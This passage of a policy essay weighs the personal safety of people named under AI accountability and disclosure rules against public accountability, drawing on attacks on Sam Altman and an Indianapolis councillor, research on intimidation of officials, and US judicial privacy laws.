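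In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, and were considering whether she had helped him, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. The court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of going to trial. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for now, and that the defendant had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No verdict has been reported in the state or federal case.

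Altman was publicly known as the head of OpenAI without any accountability rule. He had testified to the Senate and given many interviews, and the New Yorker had published a long investigation of him a few days before the attack. If prosecutors are right that the planning took weeks, the article came too late to have started the planning. Naming him in another document, such as a record of who approved a release, would have added almost no exposure.

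The other people on the list are a harder case. AI companies usually name their directors, either by choice or because securities law requires it, and investors often publicise their own deals. If companies had kept directors' names private, a few of those people might not have been on the list. But shareholders would have had to vote on directors without knowing who they were. That is a serious drawback, and the benefit is uncertain because a name alone does not reveal where someone lives.

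The list was dangerous because it included addresses, which Bovens's account of accountability does not require. Villalobos did not say where they came from or whether they were correct. If Moreno-Gama took any of them from a document that a law required someone to publish, that law directly added to the danger. If he did not, removing addresses from official documents would have made no difference in this case. For people who write disclosure rules, the source of the addresses is one of the most useful facts a trial could establish.

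The alleged threat at the headquarters was against "anyone inside" and did not involve anyone's name. Withholding the identity of every employee would not make a company's guards and cleaners any safer from someone who knows where the building is, as the shooting at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in August 2025 had already shown.

### The gunfire of 12 April

Two days after the firebombing, at about 1:40 on a Sunday morning, someone apparently fired a gun from a car near Altman's home. Security staff heard a shot and cameras recorded the number plate. Police arrested two people and seized three firearms. ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) that police said a bullet had hit the house, but that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted it deliberately.

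Other evidence suggests that the incident was not an attack on Altman. The police accused the pair of negligent discharge, or firing a gun carelessly, and wrote only of "possible shots" in the neighbourhood. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone was targeting his home.

Nobody has established a motive for the gunfire, so it does not belong in a count of attacks on people linked to AI. It could easily be counted anyway, because its time and place make a connection seem obvious. A researcher who counted headlines would record two attacks on Altman in three days, but the evidence supports only one.

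### Thirteen shots at a councillor's home

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The breaking glass woke them, but they did not realise until daylight that bullets had caused it. The shooter left a note reading "No Data Centers". Police called it an isolated, targeted incident and asked the FBI for help. They had not identified a suspect when CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reported on the case. Protect Martindale-Brightwood, a neighbourhood group opposed to a data centre, condemned the shooting and denied any involvement.

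The note makes the motive clearer than in most such cases, though whoever wrote it has not explained it. It is less clear what the shooter thought Gibson had done. When the shots were fired, Gibson had backed the data centre but had not voted on it. ABC News' *Shots fired at Indianapolis city councilman's home* (2026) linked the attack to "a recent vote", which could suggest that Gibson had cast one. The Metropolitan Development Commission, which reviews land use, held that vote on 1 April, and Gibson spoke in favour of the project at the meeting, as Mirror Indy (2026) reported. The full council did not vote until 4 May, four weeks after the shooting.

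Gibson had more influence over the outcome than a supporter usually does. The council normally approves the commission's recommendations as a batch, unless a councillor asks to consider one separately. Gibson had said he would not ask, and Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* reported that this nearly guaranteed the project would pass. Another councillor, Jesse Brown, tried to pull it from the agenda on 4 May, but only the councillor for the affected district could do that, according to Mirror Indy. The council approved the project that night.

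Residents therefore had good reason to know who Gibson was, because he was the one person who could have given them a public hearing before the council, and he had declined. In a letter of support, he argued that the project, with two buildings on 14 long-empty acres, was smaller than the others proposed around the city. He also told the commission's meeting that it would support about 300 construction jobs. The audience booed, and most of the room stood up in disapproval. Gibson had explained his position, residents had judged it, and he could lose the next election. This largely fits Bovens's definition of accountability, and it could not have happened if residents had not known who Gibson was.

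Councillors had to give their home addresses on ethics disclosure forms, which the public could read. In June the council voted to take the addresses off the forms in response to the shooting, according to Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules* (2026). The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member's home* confirmed that the scene of the shooting matched public records of where Gibson lived. His address was therefore publicly available, but the shooter may not have looked it up. A district councillor lives among constituents, and the shooter may already have known the house.

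The council was probably right to act before knowing whether removing the address would have stopped this shooting. Voters can legitimately use an address on an ethics form to check that a councillor lives in the district and whether a rezoning would affect the value of the councillor's own property. An election or ethics office can check both privately and publish the result, so the public loses very little when the address is removed. Removing Gibson's name from the record of what he did in office would be much harder to defend.

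### Threats against staff and chief executives

In November 2025, five months before the firebombing, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after learning that someone formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI had apparently expressed interest in physically harming them. According to Wired, the company's security team also advised staff to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo.

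The people at risk were known only for where they worked. No rule had published their names, and someone could wait outside without knowing them. The security team's advice shows that employees were exposed that day by badges and logos, which identified them to strangers on the street much as a staff list would have online. Covering these up did the public no harm, because people don't hold a company to account by recognising its employees in public.

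The Wall Street Journal reported on 15 July 2026 that people had threatened staff at Anthropic. Whether publishing staff names contributed depends on how the senders chose their targets. Someone who writes to a company's general inbox, or to its well-known chief executive, doesn't need published staff names. Someone who writes to a particular researcher must have learned that this person works at Anthropic and does something the sender objects to. Researchers at AI companies routinely put their names on papers and model reports to get scientific credit, not to comply with an accountability rule. If the senders picked people out of author lists, then publishing names contributed to the harm, and a law requiring more names would add to a problem that the companies' own practices had already created.

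Threats have also reached people who use AI but do not build it. The chief executive of WiseTech Global, an Australian company that makes freight software, received threats in 2026. The company had announced about 2,000 job cuts that February, which it linked to AI. This is the clearest example of a target whose name was made public under a disclosure rule, because the Australian Securities Exchange requires listed companies to announce the appointment of a chief executive. But employees facing layoffs already know who runs the company, as do its customers. Keeping the appointment secret would have hidden the name from some strangers, but it would also have hidden from shareholders who was managing their money.

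### How a published role becomes a located person

Several things have to happen before a published role leads to an attack. Somebody must come to blame whoever holds the role, learn who that is, find out where the person can be reached, and then act. For one person in a given year, the risk can be written as the product of four probabilities:

risk = P(blame) × P(name) × P(place) × P(act)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Disclosure rules mostly affect P(name) and P(place), and the effect depends on how high those already are. As an invented example, suppose someone who blames an unknown evaluator has a 5% chance of learning who the evaluator is. Publishing the name raises that to 100% and multiplies the evaluator's risk by 20. For a famous chief executive, the probability is already 100%, so publishing the name does not change the risk. Halving P(place)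 halves the risk for both.

Like the famous chief executive, Altman and Gibson were already known by name to anyone who blamed them, so only revealing where they lived could have affected their safety. The evaluator is more like a junior researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI, whose safety can depend on whether they are named.

The formula oversimplifies the problem. Publishing a name can also raise P(blame), because it is easier to be angry with a person than with "the release committee", and a crowd may grow if it has a name to repeat. News coverage of an attack can raise P(place) if it shows the victim's house. An attacker doesn't need a name to target an office, so a disclosure rule would have little effect on that risk.

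Even if the defence is right that Moreno-Gama was psychotic, it still matters how easily an attacker can find a target's address. A seriously ill person may still plan a long journey, as prosecutors say Moreno-Gama did, and an address that is hard to find would slow that person down. The delay can give relatives, doctors or police more time to notice that something is wrong. A hard-to-find address offers less protection against someone prepared to search for weeks than against someone acting on a moment's anger.

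### What a handful of cases can show

These cases show that anger about AI and data centres can lead to attacks at people's homes and endanger people who made none of the decisions, such as Gibson's son and the guards at OpenAI. They also show that this can happen without any AI law naming anyone. No AI law had yet made companies publish the names of their safety leads or evaluators, so the lack of attacks linked to such a law is not evidence that one would be safe.

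The cases are also a poor guide to how common attacks are. If the attacks on Altman's and Gibson's homes were the only two of their kind in the country in 2026, and such attacks happen independently at a steady average rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.24 a year (one every four years) to 7.2 a year. Even that range is probably too narrow, since attacks may not be independent. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote his document partly to persuade others to carry out similar attacks.

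A rate also needs a denominator, the number of people who could have been attacked. If there were 100 directors and chief executives of frontier developers, one attack in a year would be a rate of 1%. If 10,000 local officials had dealt with a data centre proposal that year, one attack would be a rate of 0.01%. Both denominators are invented. Without real ones, it is impossible to tell from these cases whether running an AI company is more dangerous than approving a data centre, or whether either is more dangerous than other prominent jobs.

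These cases came to public attention because someone was threatened or attacked. They show that most of the victims were publicly known, but not how many equally well-known people had no trouble, or how many obscure people received threats that nobody reported. Unreported threats may be common, because a junior evaluator who receives a frightening message has good reason not to tell a reporter, whose story would spread the evaluator's name further. Famous victims and serious attacks attract coverage and prosecutions, so the public record almost certainly overrepresents chief executives and firebombings compared with junior staff and threatening emails.

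Better data would include, for every threat, the target's role, whether their name and address were already public, how the sender found them, and what happened next. The most informative comparison would be between named and unnamed people in similar jobs, counting the threats each group received before and after the names were published. Companies that pay for security probably hold much of this information. They also have reasons to overstate or understate the threats, since a high total would support a request for secrecy and a low one would help with hiring. A regulator could ask every frontier developer for the same counts, using the same definition of a threat, and publish the totals by type of role without identifying anyone. The counts for unnamed staff would matter most, because they are needed to estimate how many more threats people receive when their names are published.

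## How threats change decisions and who takes the job

Counting threats would miss much of the damage they do, because a threat can succeed without anyone carrying it out. An evaluator might soften a finding after a frightening email, and a good candidate who hears about the email might turn down a job on the same team. A count would record only the email. Both outcomes weaken oversight, because whoever questions the team later will hear an account shaped by fear or find the post empty.

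### A model of bribes and threats

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models how threats change both officials' decisions and who takes the job. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials. In the model, the punishment can also be a lawsuit or a smear campaign in the press, and the officials can be appointed or elected.

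An official earns a fixed wage w. An outside group wants a favour, offers a bribe b for granting it and threatens a punishment p for refusing. Granting the favour costs the official c, which covers a bad conscience and the risk of getting caught. All four are sums of money, so p is what the official would pay to avoid the punishment. The official gives in when

w + b − c ≥ w − p

which simplifies to b + p ≥ c. The wage cancels, so in this model paying officials more does not make them harder to intimidate.

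Suppose the wage is $100,000 and c is $30,000. With bribes alone, the group must pay $30,000, and the official ends up with the equivalent of $100,000. If the group adds a threat that the official would pay $20,000 to avoid, a bribe of $10,000 is enough. An official who accepts then ends up with $100,000 + $10,000 − $30,000 = $80,000, and one who refuses ends up with $100,000 − $20,000 = $80,000. The threat therefore makes the job worth $20,000 less to both honest and corrupt officials.

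People anticipate threats when they decide whether to apply. Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the private sector pays people what their ability is worth and that the government hires the ablest applicant. If a government job pays $100,000, it can attract someone worth $100,000 when there are no threats, but only someone worth $80,000 when there are. Raising the wage to $120,000 would bring back the abler applicants, but the threat would work on them just as well. If the threats are physical, the necessary raise may be so large that limiting the threats is cheaper.

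Threats also attract groups that could not afford to rely on bribes. The group has to carry out a punishment only when an official refuses, so a threat that works costs it almost nothing. Suppose a bribe and a punishment of the same size cost the group the same amount, this cost rises with the square of the size, and two officials in three are in a position to accept. The $10,000 bribe and $20,000 threat are then the group's best combination, and the smallest favour worth pursuing is a third of what it would be with bribes alone.

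A threat changes the official's decision only if the punishment depends on that decision. If an attacker would strike whatever the official did, p appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels like the wage. The job still loses value, but the attacker gains no influence over the decision. By the prosecutors' account, the firebombing of Altman's home was closer to this kind of attack, whereas the note left at Gibson's door contained a demand. This affects how companies should name people. An evaluator on a list of forty contributors runs roughly the same risk whatever they concluded. If the company publishes the evaluator's name beside a verdict, the risk can depend on the verdict, which gives the evaluator a reason to change the verdict.

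Some groups use threats to make officials resign. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla force, demanded the resignation of 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors. Two months later two mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 had resigned.

### Attacks on Italian local politicians

Evidence from Italy supports the prediction about who applies. In *Strike One to Educate One Hundred*, Daniele (2015) studied 43 mafia murders of local politicians in Sicily, Calabria and Campania, comparing the schooling of newly elected politicians before and after each murder with the trend in similar towns. After a murder, newcomers had 1 to 1.5 fewer years of education, against an average of about 13. Newcomers' schooling had not been falling in those towns beforehand, and voters did not change which parties they supported, so the most likely explanation is that better-educated people stopped standing for office.

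The drop in neighbouring towns was about 30% as large, which suggests that an attack on one person can deter people from similar jobs elsewhere. Schooling is only a rough measure of ability, though. When Daniele compared only towns that had a murder at some point, the estimates were similar in size but mostly too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

Most intimidation is less extreme. *Mafia, Elections and Violence Against Politicians* (Daniele and Dipoppa, 2016) analyses 1,111 attacks and threats in Italy that the campaign group Avviso Pubblico recorded over four years, mainly from news reports. Only two were murders, and about two-thirds were threatening letters or arson against cars and municipal property. Italian towns vote on different dates, so Daniele and Dipoppa could separate the effect of an election from that of the season or year. Among towns with at least one recorded attack, the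 probability of an attack rose by 9 percentage points in the 30 days after a local election in the three regions where the mafia has been strongest. This increase came from towns where a new government had taken over. They found no such rise in other regions or before elections.

A new Italian mayor has 45 days to present a programme and make key appointments, so people who want to influence those decisions have the most to gain from early intimidation. People provoked simply by a politician's visibility would be more likely to attack during the campaign. The timing of the attacks, soon after local elections, therefore suggests deliberate pressure, but the data do not cover what the politicians then decided, so they cannot show that the pressure worked. Daniele and Dipoppa also cite research that found the opposite timing in national politics, with more murders of politicians before elections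 in mafia regions.

This timing complicates the case for naming a safety lead on appointment, before any scandal, because an organised group could use the announcement to try to influence the lead's first decisions. An early announcement still seems safer than one made during a dispute, since the known attacks on people linked to AI look more like the work of individuals than of groups seeking concessions.

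### Silence among Swedish politicians

Sweden's National Council for Crime Prevention surveys all the country's elected politicians every two years, and about 60% reply. *Silenced Voices* (Håkansson and Josefsson, 2026) uses about 43,000 of these responses, from 2012 to 2022. It defines violence broadly, and most of what politicians reported was psychological, such as threats on social media. In an average survey, 64% of members of parliament and 25% of local councillors had experienced some form of violence in the previous year.

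Across the whole sample, 15% had avoided taking up or commenting on an issue in the previous year because of violence or worry about it. Only about 2% had changed a decision. The second figure may be too low, because few politicians want to admit that a threat swayed them. Even 2% of Sweden's roughly 12,000 councillors would be about 240 people. Still, threats seem to keep politicians from explaining themselves much more often than they change decisions, and that damages accountability. The damage could be worse in an AI company, because a councillor who stays silent can still vote, but an evaluator's main job is to report test results.

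Håkansson (2022), in *Power has a Higher Price for Women*, found that women in ordinary elected posts experienced only slightly more violence than men, but that the gap widened with seniority. *Do Women Pay a Higher Price for Power?* (2021), which drew on three waves of the survey, reports that female mayors experienced far more violence than any other local politicians.

Women in parliament reported violence about as often as men, but 36% of them had kept quiet about an issue, compared with 20% of the men. The kind of abuse may explain part of this difference. Håkansson found that online abuse of male members mostly concerned their opinions and role, while abuse of women was more often sexual or about their gender. Members with an immigrant background were also more likely to keep quiet than other members (36% compared with 26%). Some politicians had kept quiet without experiencing violence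 themselves. If AI companies resemble parliaments in this respect, a rule that requires naming every safety lead will be much harder on some of them than on others.

### American officeholders and the decision to stand again

Ramachandran, Lee and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, surveyed more than 350 American state legislators and, in three rounds, over 1,350 local officeholders during 2023 (*Intimidation of State and Local Officeholders*, 2024). Among local officeholders, 39% said abuse had made them less willing to run for re-election, including 48% of women and 34% of men, and 39% said it had made them less willing to work on controversial topics. Among state legislators, 21% said abuse had made them less willing to work on such topics, but 53% believed it had deterred their colleagues. It is unclear from the survey whether legislators play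 down their own fear or overestimate that of their colleagues.

People who say they are less willing to run may still do so, and nobody checked what these respondents later did. The survey also reached only people who still held office, so it missed those whom abuse had already driven out and those who had never stood because of it. The *Plata o Plomo?* model is about this last group. Research on entry is harder to do, which makes Daniele's Italian study more valuable despite its extreme setting.

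Abuse in the United States has probably grown since 2023, but it is uncertain by how much. ASIS International's *Public Officials Face Violent Threats Like Never Before* (2026) cites the Impact Project, which tracks news stories about threats to public servants and found a 2,030% increase in violent threats between 2015 and 2025. Part of that increase may reflect journalists paying more attention.

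### When threats harden positions

Some people become more determined when threatened. After a critic spread the home address of Liz Ortega, a California legislator, colleagues publicly defended her. Ortega told the Brennan Center that other women had faced similar threats and that, "if anything, they double down". Another legislator said that a campaign calling her a terrorist had "really backfired", because a group of mostly right-leaning older residents became protective of her. Håkansson and Josefsson note that attacks on a politician's policies can motivate the politician to keep arguing and even earn them respect from colleagues, while attacks on someone's identity tend to do more harm.

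Dal Bó and colleagues leave this reaction out because they treat c, the cost of giving in, as fixed. If people hate yielding to a bully, a threat raises c. In the earlier example, suppose the $20,000 threat makes giving in feel $25,000 worse. Then c rises to $55,000, and the group must offer a bribe of $35,000, which is $5,000 more than without the threat. The stories of defiance come from people who stayed in office, so they do not show how common defiance is.

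A threat that hardens someone's position is no better for accountability than one that frightens them. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who regard an audience as illegitimate may cling to their views. After a firebombing, a chief executive could find it easier to dismiss peaceful critics who share some of the attacker's fears about AI. A safety lead whom strangers have threatened for delaying a release could become unwilling to accept good evidence that the model is safe.

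Threats can also change what employers and voters look for. In an earlier model, Dal Bó and Di Tella (*Capture by Threat*, 2003) concluded that a rational public may choose "strong" leaders and ignore bad press about their private lives, because such leaders are harder to coerce. An AI company could similarly prefer a safety lead who can withstand abuse. That ability is useful, but selecting for it may mean settling for worse judgement about risk.

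### Who in AI these findings apply to

Chief executives of frontier developers are the least likely to give up their posts because of threats. They earn a great deal, often own shares, and can have guards at work and at home. In a variant of the model by Dal Bó and colleagues, an official's strength s, such as popularity, reduces the punishment to p/s. Guards can have the same effect. If s is 4, a $20,000 threat has the effect of a $5,000 one, and the group in the example must raise its bribe to $25,000. Daniele and Dipoppa found no national politicians among the victims in their data and suggested that better protection was one reason, although Avviso Pubblico's focus on local government may be another.

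Even so, protection does not remove people's fear for their families. The model also assumes that outside groups threaten only public officials, which is no longer true of AI. Dal Bó and colleagues themselves cite a 2002 newspaper report about executives who turned down chief executive jobs because they feared scandal.

Junior staff are in a different position, even though many earn high salaries. Their decision to stay depends on how much better the job is than their next best option. The earlier invented figures put the added exposure at 0.1 percentage points a year for a chief executive and 2 for an evaluator. If each would pay $500,000 to avoid a serious threat, being named costs the chief executive $500 a year and the evaluator $10,000. An evaluator earning $300,000 would then do better to move to a product team for $295,000. The company could fix that with a raise of a little over $5,000,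 but the raise would not make the evaluator more willing to report an unwelcome result. Keeping the name private would help with both problems.

Trustees and outside auditors have less to gain from staying. Anthropic's trustees hold no stake in the company, so a rising share price doesn't compensate them for the risk. People who take the role out of conviction may tolerate more danger than the model implies, but they can serve the same cause in a less exposed job. An auditor can decline a contract, and a small research group is unlikely to have a security team like OpenAI's. Auditors also face the kind of non-violent pressure that the model covers, because a developer that dislikes a finding can hire someone else next time.

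The model fits civil servants best, since they cannot easily negotiate higher pay and may be able to earn far more in the private sector. Dal Bó and colleagues describe how, during Argentina's financial crisis in 2002, banks found it easy to sue the officials who regulated them. The central bank's president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity for its leadership, partly because the bank was struggling to recruit distinguished professionals to fill two vacancies on its board. Congress refused, and Blejer resigned. New York's new AI office will be in a similar position when it recruits, because it will compete for technical staff with the companies it oversees.

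Public officials also have a harder time getting guards than chief executives do. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a study that found federal campaigns spent more than $100 million on security over a decade, but only about $900,000 of that on homes. Local planning officers and junior regulators have no campaign funds. Resignations in health departments and turnover among election officials are therefore a better guide to how threats could affect AI regulators than what has happened to chief executives.

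## Judges: public names and protected addresses

American federal judges decide cases under their own names and publish their reasons, and the losing party can appeal. Since 2022 a federal law has helped them keep their home addresses off the internet while leaving their names and rulings public. They are therefore the best available test of whether a decision-maker can be publicly named and still be hard to find at home.

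### The attack on the Salas family

On 19 July 2020 a lawyer who had brought a case before Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, went to her home posing as a delivery driver. He shot and killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband, Mark. Salas, the intended victim, was elsewhere in the house. The gunman had compiled a dossier on her that included her address, according to *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025), a New Jersey Supreme Court ruling on one of the laws passed after the attack. He had found the address on the internet.

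Nobody has established whether the people who attacked Sam Altman's and Ron Gibson's homes looked up a published address. Salas's attacker did, so the attack on her home is the strongest single argument for taking addresses offline. Without a published address, he might still have followed her home from the courthouse, but that would have taken longer and risked attracting attention. The court could not reasonably have hidden her name from him, because he had been a lawyer in a case before her, and lawyers and their clients need to know who is hearing their case.

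### How the Anderl Act works

Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act in December 2022 to protect federal judges, including retired ones, and their immediate families. The act restricts "covered information", which includes home addresses, personal phone numbers, full birthdates and details of where relatives work or go to school. PolicyRisk's *Protecting Covered Information in Public Records* (2026) reproduces the act's main section, which sets different duties for government agencies, data brokers and everyone else.

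After a judge notifies an agency in writing that they are covered, the agency has 72 hours to remove the information from public view. It can still show the full record to anyone who has the judge's signed release or a court order, to financial companies that federal privacy law regulates, and to anyone who signs a confidentiality agreement. A bank, for example, can still check who owns a house.

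Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with, may not knowingly buy, sell or transfer a judge's covered information, even if the judge has not written to them. Other people and businesses have to act only after receiving a written request. They must then remove the information within 72 hours, help the judge find other copies on their websites, and stop passing the information on.

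Judges can appoint an agent to send these letters for them, or ask the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which runs the federal courts' support services, to do so. Fix the Court's *What We Can Learn From Recent FOIAs to the U.S. Marshals Service* (2026) describes two related programmes, one that removes judges' personal details from the internet and one that reimburses them for home security systems.

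The Act exempts information relevant to a news story, commentary or other speech on a matter of public concern. People may also repost information that a judge has voluntarily put online since the Act passed, or that they lawfully received from the federal government.

The remedies are slow. If a website ignores a judge's letter, the director of the Administrative Office can go to court through the Justice Department for an order to remove the address. The website has to pay only if it knowingly disobeys that order, and then it owes the judge's actual losses and legal costs. An agency that disobeys faces a fine of up to $4,000 and legal costs. A judge whose address stays online for a year without incident may have no losses to prove. Enforcement also depends on the Justice Department. John McConnell, a federal judge in Rhode Island, told Rogin and Anderson in *Federal judges describe violent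 threats amid dehumanizing attacks from political leaders* that the department's head had said the administration was at war with the courts.

Some critics said the Act was too narrow, and others said it was too broad. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that it exempted companies covered by the main credit-reporting law, which in EPIC's view include people-search websites such as Spokeo. An attacker could then pay one of these companies for an address that others had removed. PEN America, a free-expression group, warned that newsrooms afraid of penalties might stop reporting on judges' conflicts of interest. According to KRDO, other critics feared losing access to property records and to information about where a judge's spouse works. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which often challenges such laws, credited Congress for the news exemption.

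The worry about spouses is the most serious of these because a spouse's employer may be a party to the case, while an address is little help in judging impartiality. Congress put spouses' employers and addresses in the same category of information, so the public depends on the news exemption and judges' financial disclosures to find such conflicts.

### New Jersey's Daniel's Law in court

New Jersey had already passed its own statute, Daniel's Law, in November 2020. It covers federal judges and state officials, including police officers, prosecutors and child protection investigators, as well as relatives who live with them. It protects only home addresses and unpublished home phone numbers, but has much stronger penalties. A company that receives a written notice has ten business days to comply. If it doesn't, a court must award at least $1,000 for each violation.

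This minimum has led to large-scale litigation. Atlas Data Privacy, a company that helps covered people send removal notices, says more than 19,000 people have assigned it their claims. If all of them had sent notices to one website and it had missed every deadline, it would owe at least $19 million. Atlas and several police and correctional officers have sued dozens of companies, which argue that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

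Their main argument concerns fault. The original law applied only where a reasonable person would believe that publishing an address exposed someone to harassment or harm. Legislators deleted that condition in 2022 and made written notice compulsory. In 2024 a federal judge upheld the law by assuming that companies were liable only if negligent, and said that liability without fault would probably be unconstitutional. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, asked New Jersey's highest court whether that assumption was right.

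On 12 August 2026, in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held that a company can owe damages under Daniel's Law without intent, recklessness or negligence. It left the First Amendment question to the Third Circuit. Experts told Law360, in *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*, that the ruling had probably doomed the statute. The Third Circuit had still not ruled on the First Amendment question when it refused, on 18 September, to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits.

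A different appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, struck down West Virginia's version on 27 October. *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (Smalley, 2026) reports that officials there could sue a company without first telling it to remove their details. The judges also found that the law restricted speech based on subject matter. More than a dozen other states have similar laws, and those that require notice are in a stronger legal position. *Judicial Security in the Data Economy* (Ciolli, 2026) defends both the Anderl Act and the state laws against First Amendment criticism.

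The Anderl Act's slow remedies may help it survive legal challenges. A website pays only if it knowingly defies a court order to remove an address, so an honest mistake costs it little. New Jersey chose remedies that frighten data brokers more but also make its law easier to challenge.

Protecting addresses conflicted most sharply with accountability in the case of Charles Kratovil, a local journalist. He learned that Anthony Caputo, New Brunswick's police director, was registered to vote in Cape May, two hours' drive away, and wanted to report that Caputo lived too far away to do the job. An elections office had given Kratovil the full address. Caputo, who said he rented places near work on weekdays, sent Kratovil a notice under Daniel's Law asking him not to publish the address.

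In June 2025 the state's justices agreed that Kratovil's story was a matter of public concern and that he had obtained the address lawfully. They still ruled that he could name the town but not give the exact address. They found the law narrow enough because it covered only officials at particular risk, protected only two kinds of information and applied only after notice. Amy Gajda, a law professor, objected in First Amendment Watch (2025) that the court had stopped a journalist from reporting a newsworthy truth.

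Gajda is right that the ruling limits reporting, and it may lead people to ask courts to withhold other true facts. In this case, though, readers lost very little. The town's name was enough for them to judge whether Caputo lived too far away, and the house number would have mattered only to somebody who wanted to go there.

### Threats since the Act

The US Marshals Service protects federal judges and publishes the number of threats it investigates. The figures below come from its *Protective Investigations* (2026). Fiscal years begin in October, so the last row covers about eight and a half months.

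| Fiscal year | Threats to federal judges | Judges threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 403 | 302 |
| 2023 | 630 | 455 |
| 2024 | 509 | 379 |
| 2025 | 564 | 396 |
| 2026, to 15 June | 347 | 266 |

There are about 2,600 active judges, so roughly 15% of them received a threat in 2025. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for AI companies' staff. If threats had continued at the same pace for the rest of fiscal 2026, the total would have been about 490, below the year before. But the judiciary's budget request instead counts security incidents that the Marshals considered significant, and Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports that these rose 57% in 2025 and were on course to rise again. The threats in the table rose only 11% that year, so either measure alone could mislead a reader about the trend.

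Neither measure can show whether the Anderl Act works. Anyone can phone or email a judge's office without knowing where the judge lives, and the Act does nothing to stop them. One judge who heard an immigration case received more than 700 threatening calls.

Since 2025, people have sent unwanted pizzas to the homes of dozens of judges to show that they know where the judges live, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Marshals Deployments Strain Court Resources as Threats Rise*. Some senders gave the name Daniel Anderl, including on a pizza sent to McConnell after he blocked a freeze on federal funding. The deliveries show that many addresses were still discoverable more than two years after Congress acted, or that people had copied them earlier. It is not clear how the senders found the addresses or how many of the judges had asked for their details to be removed.

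Other intimidation did not depend on knowing a judge's address. People doxxed McConnell's daughter and threatened his wife. The ABA Journal's *Judges demand greater security amid escalating threats* reports that Laura Loomer, an activist with 1.7 million followers on X, posted a photo of another judge's daughter. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's top lawyer published a list of judges he called the worst of the worst. Hiding his address might have helped Judge John Coughenour, however. After he blocked one of President Trump's executive orders, somebody "swatted" him, which means making a false emergency call to send armed police to a person's home.

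*US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (ABC News, 2026) reports that two groups of researchers have since interviewed judges about the effects. In one study, of 34 judges, a judge described being gripped by fear and spending nearly an hour considering a different ruling to protect their family, before deciding as the law required. This is close to the situation Dal Bó and colleagues modelled, in which the threat nearly outweighs what a person would lose by giving in. One case among 34 judges can't reliably show how often this happens, and a judge who had given in would have had good reason not to say so.

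### Redacted financial disclosures

Federal judges file yearly public reports of their investments, outside income, gifts and paid travel. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal compared these reports with court records and found that 131 judges had improperly heard cases involving companies in which they or their families held shares. The newspaper needed the judges' names, holdings and cases to do this.

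Judges can ask for a safety exemption. GAO, the spending watchdog that works for Congress, explained in 2018 that the judiciary's governing body must consult the Marshals and find that revealing the information could endanger the judge or a family member. A specialist who prepares financial disclosure reports advised judges that the usual question is whether the detail would make it easier for someone who wishes a judge harm to find the judge, or a relative, "in an unsecured location" (*Instructions from FD preparer*, later published by Fix the Court, 2021).

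Most judges do not ask to have their financial disclosure reports redacted. The Center for Public Integrity found that the judiciary had partly redacted 154 of the nearly 4,400 reports it released in 2011, or 3.5%, and had refused only four requests made on security grounds. The low number of refusals could mean that judges ask only when they have good reason, or that the committee is reluctant to refuse. Appellate judges seem to use the exemption far more. *Legal site releases judges' financial disclosure data*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports redactions in 112 of 257 appellate judges' reports for 2012, or 44%. Appellate judges' cases are often more prominent, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The two counts may also have defined redaction differently.

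One of those redactions hid the details of more than $20,000 in teaching income. Safety is a plausible reason, because someone who teaches at the same university every week is easy to find there. But if the university is a party in one of the judge's cases, the judge has a conflict of interest that readers of the redacted report would not know to look for. The judiciary could publish the amount and the kind of employer while withholding the employer's name. A court official with the full report could check it against the judge's cases.

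Fix the Court's *It's Disclosure Deadline Day* (2025) complained of "frivolous redactions", such as the name of a spouse's employer or the city of a second home. It also blamed redactions for delays, since each request goes through a lengthy review with the Marshals. According to Fix the Court's *Financial Disclosure Tidbits* (2025), only about half of the reports appear online by the legal deadline. A late report can be as useless as a redacted one if the judge has already decided the case. Fix the Court campaigns for more openness and is likely to view redactions unfavourably, but its complaint about spouses' employers fits the purpose of the reports, which is to reveal conflicts. The city of a second home is a weaker example because it rarely bears on a case.

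### Faceless judges in Colombia and Peru

Some countries have kept judges' identities secret. In the 1980s drug traffickers and armed groups killed many Colombian judges, and from the early 1990s the country tried drug and terrorism cases before judges whose identity the defendants did not know. The judges sat behind one-way glass, spoke through devices that distorted their voices and did not sign their rulings by name. Colombia kept these courts until 1999. Peru introduced similar ones in 1992, during its war with the Shining Path and the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement, and used them until 1997. In Peru's military trials for treason, the judges were serving officers.

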